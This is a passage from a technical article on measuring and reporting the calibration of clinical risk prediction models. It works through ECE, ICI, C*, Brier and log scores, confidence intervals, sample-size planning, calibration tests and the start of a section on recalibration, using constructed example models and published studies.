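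The ECE depends on the bins. Merging groups 2, 3 and 4, whose errors largely cancel, would lower model A's ECE to 0.05. With all 200 patients in a single bin, it would be 0.03, the difference between the average predicted risk and the event rate. Merging bins can lower the ECE but never raise it. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number and type of bins. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) argues that every binning method must trade detail against chance variation. The maximum calibration error is the most sensitive to chance variation because a single bin with a few patients can determine it.

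Some machine learning papers calculate the ECE from plots of confidence against accuracy. This method gives an ECE of 0 for the earlier cancer example, even though both predicted risks were 10 percentage points too low.

The integrated calibration index, or ICI, replaces the bins with a smoothed curve g:

ICI = (1 / N) × Σ |p − g(p)|

If the curve passes through model A's five event rates, the ICI is 0.07, the same as the ECE. With the fitted logistic line as the curve, the ICI is 0.069. Austin and colleagues define three related measures, also based on the distance between each patient's predicted risk and the curve. E50 is the median distance, E90 the 90th percentile and Emax the maximum. For model A they are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.15. Half the patients have an error of 5 percentage points or less, and a fifth have an error of 15 points. Smoothing millions of predictions is slow, so Habbous and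 colleagues replaced the curve with 100 bins. They call the result an equivalent of the ICI, but it uses the ECE formula.

Like the ECE, the ICI does not show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. Comparing the ICI with the difference between the average predicted risk and the event rate can partly show this. ADNEX had an ICI of 0.094 and an ECE of 0.091. In the same women, 48.5% of the tumors were malignant, and the O/E ratio implies an average predicted risk of about 39.5%, a difference of 0.090. The three values are close because ADNEX's risks were too low across almost the whole range. Model A's average gap of 0.07 is more than twice its difference of 0.03 because its risks are too low in some groups and too high in others.

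The estimated calibration index, or ECI, averages the squared gaps, which gives large errors more weight:

ECI = (1 / N) × Σ (p − g(p))²

Model A's value is 0.0075. Some researchers multiply this measure by 100, so that it runs from 0 to 100. Palazón-Bru, Folgado-de la Rosa and colleagues (2017) warn in *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems* that a low value on this scale does not guarantee good calibration, and they cite poorly calibrated models with an ECI of 1.67. This is less surprising after taking the square root, because a mean squared gap of 0.0167 corresponds to a typical error of about 13 percentage points.

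Van Calster and colleagues divide the ECI by the value it would have if the event rate were the same at every predicted risk:

Scaled ECI = Σ (p − g(p))² / Σ (p − ȳ)²

This gives 0.089 for model A and 0.105 for ADNEX. The scaled version can make models hard to compare, because a model with widely spread risks has a larger denominator. For example, models C and D both score 0.26, although model C's mean squared gap is about five times as large as model D's.

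### C*, which needs no bins or curve

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues proposed a measure in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that avoids both bins and smoothing. Sadatsafavi and Petkau call it C*. The analyst calculates it in three steps:

1. Sort the patients from lowest to highest predicted risk.
2. Go through them in order, keeping a running total of y − p, the observed events minus the expected ones.
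3. Find the point at which this total is farthest from 0, ignoring its sign, and divide by N.

As a formula, with the patients numbered in order of predicted risk:

C* = max over k of (1 / N) × |Σ (y − p) for patients 1 to k|

For model A the running total after each group is +2, +4, +4, 0 and −6, so C* is 6/200, or 0.03. The total rises in the first two groups, where more patients had events than model A predicted, stays the same in the third, and falls by 10 over the last two. The final total divided by N is the difference between the event rate and the average predicted risk, so C* can't be smaller than the absolute value of that difference.

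*Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (2025) recommends C* as an alternative to Emax and the ICI because two analysts using it on the same data will get the same answer. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues call C* ECCE-MAD, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that it is identical to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov calibration error.

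C* equals the average absolute gap only when all the errors go in the same direction. Otherwise the errors partly cancel in the running total and C* is smaller. For model A, C* is 0.03 and the ICI is 0.07. A variant, ECCE-R, is the distance between the highest and lowest points of the running total, including its starting point of 0. For model A this is 10/200, or 0.05, because the model predicted 10 more events than occurred in groups 4 and 5 combined.

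Sadatsafavi and Petkau's formula assumes that no two patients have the same predicted risk. In model A, 40 patients share each risk, so the analyst should record the running total only at the end of each group. Otherwise, C* depends on the order of the rows. If the patients with events came first within every group, C* would be 0.062 instead of 0.03.

The table compares the measures for the four miscalibrated or uninformative models. Model B, whose predicted risks equal the event rates, has an O/E ratio and a slope of 1 and scores 0 on every other measure.

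| Measure | Model A | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O/E ratio | 0.92 | 1.11 | 1 | 1 |
| Intercept, slope fixed at 1 | −0.20 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope | 0.65 | 0.28 | 1.00 | Cannot be estimated |
| Intercept, joint fit | −0.30 | −0.31 | 0.00 | Cannot be estimated |
| ECE | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C* | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0 |

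Model E predicts a 35% risk for every patient, so all its patients fall in one bin. The event rate in that bin is also 35%, which gives an ECE of 0. The model is moderately calibrated but cannot rank patients by risk, so its AUC-ROC is 0.5. In new patients with an event rate of 33%, its ECE would be only 0.02. Its calibration slope cannot be estimated because the regression needs predicted risks that vary.

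Model E also casts doubt on Van Calster and colleagues' guidance, which classifies the ECE, the ECI and the ICI as strictly proper, meaning that only the correct risks achieve the best expected value. They based this on a simulation that compared the correct risks with ten distorted versions, none of which gave everyone the same risk. In their samples of 1,000 patients, the correct risks had an average ECE of 0.033, because chance alone produces some differences between predicted and observed risks. Giving every patient the true event rate of 30.4% would produce an average ECE of about 0.012. A researcher who chose between these two models by ECE alone would therefore usually choose the one that gives everyone the same risk, which is useless for telling patients apart.

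### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score compares each predicted risk directly with the outcome:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. The score is strictly proper, so on average a model like E cannot score better than the true risks, but it measures more than calibration.

When a group of patients shares a predicted risk p and has an event rate r, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none) is (p − r)² + r(1 − r). For model A's group 5, this is 0.15² + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.2325. The first term is the calibration error. The second would remain even if p equaled r, because some patients have the event and others do not.

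Averaging over the groups leads to a formula that *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) attributes to Murphy:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

- Uncertainty is ȳ(1 − ȳ), which depends only on the overall event rate. Here it is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275.
- Resolution is the average of (r − ȳ)², weighted by group size. It measures how far apart the groups' event rates are, and is 0.044 for model A.
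- Reliability is the weighted average of (p − r)². Despite its name, lower is better. It is 0.0075 for model A, the same as the unscaled ECI.

Model A's Brier score is therefore 0.2275 − 0.044 + 0.0075, or 0.191. The formula is exact only if everyone in a bin has the same predicted risk. Otherwise, differences in predicted risk within a bin add a remainder.

| Model | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score | Log score |
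|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2275 | 0.0440 | 0.0075 | 0.1910 | 0.571 |
| B | 0.2275 | 0.0440 | 0 | 0.1835 | 0.547 |
| C | 0.2275 | 0.0440 | 0.0392 | 0.2227 | 0.869 |
| D | 0.2275 | 0.0440 | 0.0080 | 0.1915 | 0.568 |
| E | 0.2275 | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.647 |

Miscalibration accounts for only 4% of model A's Brier score. A large calibration error can also have a modest effect on the Brier score in real data. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, the ICI fell from 0.094 to 0.014, while the Brier score fell from 0.133 to 0.118.

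The log score, also called log loss or cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

Log score = −(1 / N) × Σ [y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

It is also strictly proper, and lower values are better. Some papers give the total instead of the average. Van Calster and colleagues report a total of 370 for ADNEX, an average of 0.41 per woman.

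The two scores differ most for confident predictions that turn out wrong. One patient can add at most 1 to the sum of squares in the Brier score, but there is no limit to what one patient can add to the sum of logarithms in the log score. Model C predicted a 99% risk for 12 patients who did not have the event. Each adds 4.6 to its sum of logarithms, and together they account for about a third of the total. This is why model C does slightly better than model E on the Brier score but much worse on the log score.

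Hoessly gives an example of a patient whose true risk is 10%. The expected Brier score is 0.10 for a prediction of 0% and 0.1125 for a prediction of 25%. The 0% prediction scores better, even though it rules the event out completely, because 0% is closer to 10% than 25% is. The expected log score is 0.40 for the 25% prediction but infinite for the 0% prediction, since the event can happen. The log score's ranking seems more sensible for a doctor who might send a patient home because of a predicted risk of 0%.

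### Why a lower Brier score need not mean better calibration

Many papers treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* says that lower values indicate better calibration, and *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) says that 0 indicates perfect calibration and 1 complete miscalibration. These statements are misleading because the score also reflects other qualities, as both papers acknowledge.

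A model can have a lower Brier score than another model and still be less well calibrated. In the same 200 patients, model A has a Brier score of 0.191 and model E has 0.2275, but model E is perfectly calibrated and model A is not. Model A scores lower because its advantage in resolution, 0.044, is larger than its penalty for miscalibration, 0.0075.

A perfectly calibrated model does not have to score 0 either. Model B, for example, scores 0.1835. A model scores 0 only if it gives a risk of 100% to every patient who has the event and 0% to every patient who does not. Hoessly argues that in practice a score of 0 suggests an error or overfitting, because most patients' true risks lie between 0% and 100%.

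Comparisons between populations are even less reliable. Hoessly simulated outcomes from two models based on a US health survey, one for osteoporosis (prevalence 7%) and one for smoking (26.3%). The table shows the median Brier scores in samples of 1,000.

| Outcome | Correct risks | Every risk 10 percentage points too high |
|---|---|---|
| Osteoporosis | 0.054 | 0.064 |
| Smoking | 0.168 | 0.178 |

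The inflated osteoporosis risks would predict more than twice as many cases as occur, yet they have a far lower Brier score than the correct risks for smoking. An error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected score. If a patient's true risk rises from 10% to 20% and the prediction is correct both times, the expected score rises by 0.07.

Even in the same population, models with equal Brier scores can differ greatly in calibration. In another of Hoessly's simulations, the true risks were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Raising every predicted risk by 10 percentage points gave a median Brier score of 0.176, and so did moving each one up or down by 10 points at random. The upward shift made the average predicted risk 9.5 points too high, rather than 10, because risks cannot exceed 100%. The random shifts left the average correct, and the calibration curve would lie on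 the diagonal across most of the scale, since patients with the same predicted risk are equally likely to have a true risk 10 points above or below it.

These random errors violate strong calibration, but the ECE, ICI and C* cannot detect them. The Brier and log scores are sensitive to them but cannot distinguish them from a shift in all the risks or from outcomes that are hard to predict.

To allow for different event rates, many researchers report a scaled Brier score, 1 − Brier/[ȳ(1 − ȳ)]. It is 0 for a model that gives everyone the event rate and 1 for a model that predicts every outcome perfectly. Model A's is 0.16 and model B's is 0.19. A value near 0 does not prove that a model is bad. In Hoessly's simulation, perfectly correct osteoporosis risks typically had a Brier score only 0.011 below that of giving everyone the event rate. The Brier score is most useful for comparing models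 on the same patients, but the reader still needs separate measures to see whether calibration explains the difference.

### What to report together

A smoothed reliability diagram with confidence intervals is the most informative single item. It would reveal the errors in model D's predicted risks, which the O/E ratio and slope miss, and show where they occur, which the ICI cannot. Van Calster and colleagues treat the numerical measures as optional because each either describes calibration only partly or hides the direction of the error.

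Three numbers are still worth adding: the O/E ratio for the average risk, the slope for the spread of the predictions and the ICI for the typical size of the error. A report can add E90 or Emax when a large error in a few patients would matter. For model A, it might give an O/E ratio of 0.92, a slope of 0.65, an ICI of 0.07 and an E90 of 0.15, each with a confidence interval. The report should name the smoothing method and, if it includes an intercept, state whether the slope was fixed at 1. It should also give the AUC-ROC and net benefit, because a model like E would pass every calibration check that can be calculated for it.

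The main reporting guideline for such studies requires less than this. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out a 27-item checklist that replaces an earlier version from 2015 and covers both regression and machine learning. Several items bear on calibration:

- Researchers should specify every measure and plot they used to evaluate the model, and explain why they chose them (item 12e).
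- They should describe any recalibration that followed the evaluation (12f) and report the updated model and its performance (24).
- They should describe how they calculated the predicted risks in the evaluation (12g), the detail missing from the methods section of the liver failure study.
- If they corrected for class imbalance, they should say why and how, and whether they recalibrated the model afterward (13).
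- They should report performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups (23a).

TRIPOD+AI also requires the abstract to name the performance measures and give the estimates with confidence intervals. According to its glossary, calibration is best assessed with a smoothed curve based on individual patients, but the checklist mentions calibration only as an example of what researchers might evaluate. It does not require any particular measure, such as a slope or an O/E ratio, because it is meant to guide how researchers report their work, not how they evaluate a model. A study can therefore follow TRIPOD+AI in full and still leave readers unable to tell whether its predicted risks are right.

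## How many patients the check needs

Model A's O/E ratio of 0.92, slope of 0.65 and ICI of 0.07 come from only 200 patients, 70 of whom had the event. Another 200 patients from the same population would give somewhat different values. A confidence interval shows how much each value could plausibly vary, and the number of patients a team needs depends largely on how wide an interval it can accept.

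### Confidence intervals for each measure

Analysts calculate the interval for the O/E ratio on the log scale. The variance of log(O/E) is approximately:

(1 − event rate) / number of events

For model A this is 0.65/70, or 0.0093, so the standard error is 0.096. The logarithm of 0.92 is −0.08. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval from 0.76 to 1.11. The true number of events could be anywhere from 24% below the model's prediction to 11% above it, so we can't tell from these patients whether model A's average risk is right.

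The precision of the slope also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. Let q be a patient's event rate according to the fitted line. Then:

SE(slope) = 1 / √(W × V)

W is the sum of q(1 − q) over all patients, and V is the variance of the logits L, with each patient weighted by q(1 − q). The standard error formula is a rearrangement of the one in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025). For model A, W is 36.7 and V is 2.13, which gives a standard error of 0.113 and an interval from about 0.42 to 0.87. The interval excludes 1, so chance is unlikely to explain why model A's risks are too extreme.

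The ICI has no such formula, so analysts use the same bootstrap as for the confidence band around a calibration curve. They refit the smoothed curve to each resampled set of 200 validation patients and calculate the ICI from it. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the limits of the interval. The same method works for the ECE, E90 and C*. This bootstrap never refits the risk model, unlike the one for internal validation. If the analysis weights patients to allow for those who left the study early, analysts need to recalculate the weights for each bootstrap sample, as in the steps for *calibmsm*, an R package for calibration plots.

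The ICI tends to be larger in bootstrap samples than in the actual data, because it can't be negative and resampling adds chance variation to a curve that already contains some. With the five event rates as the curve, model A's ICI would average about 0.09 in the bootstrap samples, compared with 0.07 in the actual data. A bootstrap interval for the ICI will also almost never include 0, even for a perfectly calibrated model, so an interval that excludes 0 is not evidence of miscalibration.

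### Why the ECE and ICI are too high in small samples

If 40 patients each have a true risk of 30%, the number who have the event will usually differ from 12 by chance. The ECE includes the size of each bin's gap but not its direction, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of canceling out.

The size of this effect can be approximated from the standard error of each bin's event rate, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a bin of n patients with risk p. The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard error, so a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.8 times the average standard error per bin. The table applies this approximation to model A's predicted risks, with all figures after the first column in percentage points.

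| Predicted risk | Standard error | Gap expected by chance | Model A's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 15% | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 30% | 7.2 | 5.8 | 0 |
| 55% | 7.9 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 85% | 5.6 | 4.5 | 15 |
| Average | 6.0 | 4.8 | 7 |

If all of model A's predicted risks were correct, its ECE would still average about 0.05 in samples like this, and it would be 0.07 or more in about one sample in eight. The ECE alone is therefore weak evidence against the model. The slope is stronger evidence because it reflects the pattern of the errors. Model A's risks are too low at the bottom of the scale and too high at the top, and this pattern rarely occurs by chance.

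The chance part of the ECE grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. With ten bins of 20 patients each, it would be about 0.07, as large as model A's actual ECE with five bins. With 2,000 patients in five bins, it would be about 0.015.

Smoothing does not remove the problem. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated validation studies of a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. They generated the outcomes from the model's own predicted risks, so the model was perfectly calibrated, but its ICI still averaged 0.020 in samples of 461 patients (about 100 events) and 0.014 in samples of 922. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* explains that averaging the patients' true errors would give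 an unbiased ICI, but analysts have only estimates of those errors from a smoothed curve, each with its own standard error. The paper proposes corrections that work with any flexible calibration curve.

For binned measures, several researchers subtract an estimate of the chance part. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, adopted a correction from weather forecasting for the squared error:

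Debiased squared error = Σ (n / N) × [(mean predicted risk − event rate)² − event rate × (1 − event rate) / (n − 1)]

Debiasing lowers Model A's estimated squared error from 0.0075 to 0.0028, and so its typical error from about 9 percentage points to 5. Model B, whose predicted risks equal the observed event rates, gets −0.0047. The correction makes the estimate right on average, but it can also make it negative. In an experiment in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) with a true error of zero, the debiased estimates were closer to zero than the uncorrected ones. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) builds an interval for the squared error from a similar estimator, whose distribution is close to normal in large samples.

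The correction for the ordinary ECE is less complete. Kumar and colleagues draw new event rates for each bin from a normal distribution around the observed rate, calculate the average ECE of these draws, and subtract its excess over the original ECE from the original. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with a faster integral. For model A, the draws average 0.088, an excess of 0.018, so the debiased ECE is about 0.05. But if model A's risks were all correct, its ECE would still average about 0.05, and the correction would lower that only to about 0.03, because the draws are centered on event rates that already include chance errors.

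*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* warns that a team will reject well-calibrated models too often if it ignores the upward bias in ECE and treats any sizable value as proof of miscalibration. Wide bins can bias ECE downward by hiding real errors, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. When Kumar and colleagues tested an image classifier on 25,000 images, they estimated a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice as high.

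### Planning a validation study

For years, researchers planned validation studies around a rule of at least 100 events and 100 patients without the event. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) traces this rule partly to a study of statistical power that calculated how many patients would give an 80% chance of detecting, for example, a difference of 0.1 in the AUC-ROC. Later studies recommended 200 of each for calibration curves. In one review of published validations, just under half of the studies had fewer than 100 events.

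The precision of the calibration slope depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread, as well as on the number of events. In simulations by Snell and colleagues, 100 events were enough for a confidence interval 0.4 wide when the event was rare and the predicted risks were widely spread. When the risks were tightly clustered, the interval was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events. They also cite a real validation of a model for complications of pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy disorder, where the interval ran from 0.48 to 1.32 despite 185 events.

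*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) recommends basing the sample size on the precision the study needs. The team chooses an acceptable confidence interval width for each performance measure, calculates how many patients each measure requires, and recruits the largest of these numbers. The calculation needs the expected event rate, the AUC-ROC and the distribution of predicted risks, which the team can usually take from the original development study.

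Their worked example is the ISARIC 4C model, which predicts whether adults admitted to hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. They expected an event rate of 43% and wanted an interval for the O/E ratio about 0.22 wide, roughly 0.90 to 1.12. This requires a standard error of 0.056 for log(O/E). Setting (1 − 0.43)/events equal to 0.056² gives 182 events, or 423 patients. An interval 0.1 wide for the AUC-ROC needs 347 patients, and net benefit needs up to 407. A slope interval 0.3 wide needs 949, so that is the size of the study. (The software command printed with the example specifies a width of 0.12 for the O/E ratio instead of 0.22. By the same formula, that would take about 1,400 patients.)

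Researchers can't easily tell from a slope interval alone whether a reliability diagram will be precise enough, so Riley and colleagues suggest simulating 100 or more studies of the planned size, with a perfectly calibrated model, and drawing all their calibration curves on one plot. The table shows how far apart the curves were for the ISARIC 4C model over most of the range of predicted risks. The slope interval widths in the first two rows can be calculated from the width in the third, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients.

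| Patients | Events | Width of slope interval | Spread of the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 0.6 | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 466 | 200 | 0.4 | 15 to 20 percentage points |
| 949 | 408 | 0.3 | 5 to 15 percentage points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 0.2 | 5 to 10 percentage points |

With 100 events, two teams testing the same perfect model could publish noticeably different calibration curves. Increasing the sample from 949 to 2,137 patients helps much less, and Riley and colleagues doubt that it would justify the cost. They add that the curves need to be precise at least around the risk thresholds doctors use to make decisions.

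The number of patients needed depends on the assumed calibration slope. For model A, a confidence interval 0.3 wide for the slope requires about 440 patients if the true slope is 0.65, but about 690 if the predicted risks are correct. Riley and colleagues recommend assuming a slope of 1, which is the cautious choice. The number also depends on the population. For the thrombosis model, Snell and colleagues wanted a slope interval only 0.2 wide, which required 2,430 patients with 531 events in a population with a 22% event rate, and 3,156 patients with 400 events in a second population with a 13% event rate. In the first population, an interval 0.1 wide for the AUC-ROC required only 385 patients, so a study designed to measure discrimination can be far too small to check calibration.

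A tailored calculation can also give a smaller number than the old rule. Palazón-Bru and colleagues developed one for scoring systems and applied it to a score that predicts death in intensive care. They needed only 69 deaths among 640 patients, mainly because they accepted an estimated calibration index of up to 1.25 on the scale from 0 to 100, which corresponds to a typical error of about 11 percentage points. With a limit of 0.25, or 5 percentage points, they needed 430 deaths.

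These calculations give the average interval width to expect, so any one study may get a wider interval. Sadatsafavi and colleagues offer a stricter rule, under which the sample must be large enough to give, for instance, a 90% chance of an interval no wider than the target. Their method also allows for uncertainty about the assumed event rate and model performance. If the only question is whether using a model at one threshold beats treating everyone or no one, they suggest weighing the expected gain in net benefit from more data. In their COVID-19 example, this required considerably fewer patients than measuring calibration precisely.

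A team should recruit extra patients to allow for missing data. If 5% are likely to lack an outcome or a predictor, the number needed rises from 949 to 999. When the dataset already exists, as with the 768 women in the Pima data, the team can use the same calculation to find how much precision to expect from that number of patients.

### The sample needed to develop a model

A validation sample has to be large enough to measure a model's errors. Keeping those errors small requires a large enough development sample, and the size needed depends heavily on how many predictors the team considers. Extra patients in one sample do not make up for too few in the other.

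A widely used method for regression models sets the size of the development sample so that the expected calibration slope in new patients is 0.9. In *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025) object that 0.9 is only an average. Different samples of the recommended size can produce models with very different slopes, especially when there are few predictors. They propose choosing a sample size that gives, say, an 80% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15.

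Missing data increase the number of patients needed. In *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026) simulated development samples that met the current minimum size but lacked some predictor values. The expected calibration slope often fell below 0.9, and in some scenarios it took twice as many patients to match models developed on complete data.

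The usual validation intervals treat the model as fixed, so they also omit the uncertainty that comes from a small development sample. In a case study, Sadatsafavi and colleagues estimated how much each measure would vary if both development and validation were repeated with new patients. Development accounted for 78% of the variance of the calibration slope but only 12% of the variance of the Brier score. More validation patients would have given a more precise estimate of how that model performed, but would not have shown how reliable the method used to develop it was.

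### A simulation with known true risks

In October 2026 Khaled Ebrahim, a statistician at Alexandria University, registered a plan to test how many patients a model needs. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* reports the results. Tabular foundation models are neural networks already trained on large numbers of simulated data tables. A user supplies the development data, and the network returns risks for new patients without further fitting. These models do well on small samples, so they might seem to reduce the number of patients needed.

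Ebrahim compared three of them (TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2) with FLIC, a penalized form of logistic regression that stays stable when there are few events and makes the average predicted risk equal the event rate. The comparison also included four other established methods, among them ordinary logistic regression and boosted trees. The data were simulated, so each patient's true risk was known and could be used instead of the outcome to calculate the ICI, slope and intercept. This removed most of the chance variation that affects ordinary validation studies.

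The 48 main scenarios combined three event rates (3%, 10% and 30%), four development sizes (200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients) and four relationships between predictors and outcome. One relationship was linear on the logit scale, one was curved, one included interactions and one had an asymmetric link between the predictors and the risk. Ten more scenarios added complications such as extreme predictor values or 22 irrelevant predictors. In each scenario, Ebrahim drew 150 to 200 development samples for the foundation models and 500 for the established methods. Each evaluation sample had 1,000 patients, or 3,334 when the event rate was 3%.

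Under the plan, a foundation model also counted as equivalent to FLIC if the whole 95% interval for the difference in true ICI was within 0.01 of 0, or within 0.003 at an event rate of 3%. A model counted as weakly calibrated if its average predicted risk was within 1 percentage point of the true average (0.3 points at a 3% event rate), its calibration intercept was within 0.1 of 0 and its calibration slope was within 0.1 of 1. Ebrahim then looked for the smallest development sample size at which at least 80% of samples produced a weakly calibrated model.

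At event rates of 3% and 10%, none of the fitted models reached 80% at any sample size. At 30%, a few just reached it with 3,000 patients. The table shows the share of samples of 3,000 patients that gave a weakly calibrated model, with ranges covering the four relationships.

| Event rate | FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35% to 50% | 1% to 3% |
| 10% | 63% to 78% | 8% to 13% |
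| 30% | 75% to 83% | 29% to 39% |

FLIC had similar difficulty when the true relationship was the kind it assumes, so the limited sample was a cause, not only a wrong choice of model. The standard calculation gives a required sample size of 323 to 1,845 patients in these scenarios. It aims for an expected slope of 0.9, which is at the edge of what Ebrahim accepted, so many samples of the recommended size were bound to fail. A team that can tolerate a slope of 0.85 would need fewer patients.

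The foundation models were rarely better than FLIC. In true ICI, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 were each equivalent to it in 44 of the 48 main scenarios. The only clear gains came with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events. With so few events, FLIC's predicted risks were far too extreme, with a median calibration slope of 0.53 in the linear scenario. TabICLv2 did worse, largely because of a default setting that makes its predictions more extreme. When Ebrahim changed this setting at an event rate of 10%, the share of models with 3,000 patients that achieved weak calibration rose from 8%–13% to 62%–71%.

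The second part of the study weakens the conclusion that the methods are about equal. Ebrahim drew 1,000 more designs at random, with 4 to 30 predictors instead of the usual eight. The foundation models had a true ICI more than 0.01 better than FLIC's in 25% to 38% of these designs, depending on the model. Most of these designs had small samples and many predictors. The foundation models were never worse by that much in any of the 1,000 designs. They may therefore be the better choice for a small dataset with many predictors, but the resulting model still needs checking, and possibly recalibrating on local patients.

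### Tests of calibration and their P values

Many papers report a goodness-of-fit test instead of an interval. Its P value is the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one if all the predicted risks were correct. The tests differ in the kind of discrepancy they measure:

- The Hosmer–Lemeshow test divides patients into groups, usually ten, by predicted risk. For each group it squares the difference between observed and expected events and divides by the variance expected by chance. The total follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as groups in validation data, or two fewer in development data.
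- The Cox test asks whether a logistic regression of the outcome on the logit fits significantly better than a line with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.
- The GiViTI test extends the Cox test by allowing the fitted line to bend if the data support it. It accompanies a plot called a calibration belt.
- Spiegelhalter's test compares the Brier score with the score expected if the predicted risks were correct. For model A these are 0.191 and 0.152.

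The table gives P values for models A and D in the 200 constructed patients, using five groups for the Hosmer–Lemeshow test.

| Test | Model A | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Hosmer–Lemeshow | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Cox | 0.008 | 1.00 |
| Spiegelhalter | 0.006 | 0.61 |

All three tests detect model A's errors. The GiViTI result should be close to the Cox result, because a straight line fits model A's errors almost perfectly. Model D passes every test in the table, although its ECE is higher than model A's. The Cox test misses model D's errors because they cancel out in the fitted line. Spiegelhalter's test gives almost no weight to errors near a predicted risk of 50%, so its result is barely affected by the group with a predicted risk of 55%, in which 70% of patients had the event. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test can detect model D's errors, but 200 patients are too few. With the same event rates in 400 patients,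 its P value would be 0.005.

A large P value from a small sample is therefore not evidence of calibration. With only 100 patients and the same event rates, the Cox test for model A would have given a P value of 0.09, and a paper might have reported "no significant miscalibration". *Clinical and Echocardiographic Determinants of Moderate Heart Failure in Children* reports Hosmer–Lemeshow P values of 0.229 in the development data and 0.102 after leaving out one patient at a time. It sensibly notes that the test depends on sample size and treats it as supplementary.

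Ebrahim's simulation shows how often tests miss real miscalibration even in larger samples. It included 11 tests. One was EDGE, which Ebrahim helped to develop and which is designed to detect typical shapes of miscalibration across risk groups. When the predicted risks were correct, most of the tests wrongly rejected them in about 5% of samples, the intended rate. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test also averaged close to 5% but varied more across scenarios. The next table shows how often four of the tests detected real miscalibration in evaluation samples of 1,000 or 3,334 patients.

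| Test | True ICI of 0.01 | True ICI of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Cox, GiViTI and EDGE | 40% to 42% | 98% |
| Hosmer–Lemeshow | 35% | 94% |

An average error of 1 percentage point is minor when the event rate is 30% but serious when it is 3%, and these tests usually missed it. The le Cessie–van Houwelingen test, which also uses the patients' predictor values, did best, detecting the error 56% of the time. Spiegelhalter's test was among the weakest. EDGE clearly outperformed Hosmer–Lemeshow but barely outperformed the much older Cox test.

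Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because a test can reject a model for errors too small to affect anyone's treatment. A confidence interval avoids both problems if the team decides beforehand how much error it can accept. For example, the team might require the whole interval for the calibration slope to lie between 0.8 and 1.2. A model tested on too few patients would then fail the check, whereas it would probably pass one based on a P value.

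## Recalibrating a model that fails the check

A team whose model fails a calibration check may be able to recalibrate it instead of building a new one. Recalibrating means passing the predicted risks through a function fitted to observed outcomes. To fit that function, the team needs a recalibration sample of patients with known outcomes, drawn from the population in which it will use the model. In the formulas below, p is the model's original predicted risk for a patient, L is the logit of p, and q is the recalibrated risk.

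The table shows six methods applied to model A, with its 200 constructed patients as the recalibration sample. Seventy of these patients had the event, and the event rates in the five groups were 10%, 20%, 30%, 45% and 70%.

| Method | Numbers estimated | Model A's risks | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5%, 15%, 30%, 55%, 85% | 76 |
| Intercept update | 1 | 4%, 13%, 26%, 50%, 82% | 70 |
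| Temperature scaling | 1 | 11%, 23%, 36%, 53%, 77% | 80 |
| Logistic recalibration | 2 | 10%, 20%, 30%, 46%, 70% | 70 |
| Beta calibration | 3 | 10%, 20%, 30%, 46%, 70% | 70 |
| Isotonic regression | 1 per step (here 5) | 10%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 70% | 70 |
| Venn-Abers prediction | 2 per step (here 10) | 12%, 21%, 31%, 45%, 69% | 71 |

### Intercept update

The smallest change adds the same number to every patient's logit:

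logit(q) = a + L

Here a is the calibration intercept, fitted with the slope fixed at 1. The analyst adds it to the model's own intercept, which corrects the average predicted risk but not the spread of the predictions. For example, Model A still predicts a risk of 82% for patients whose event rate is 70%.

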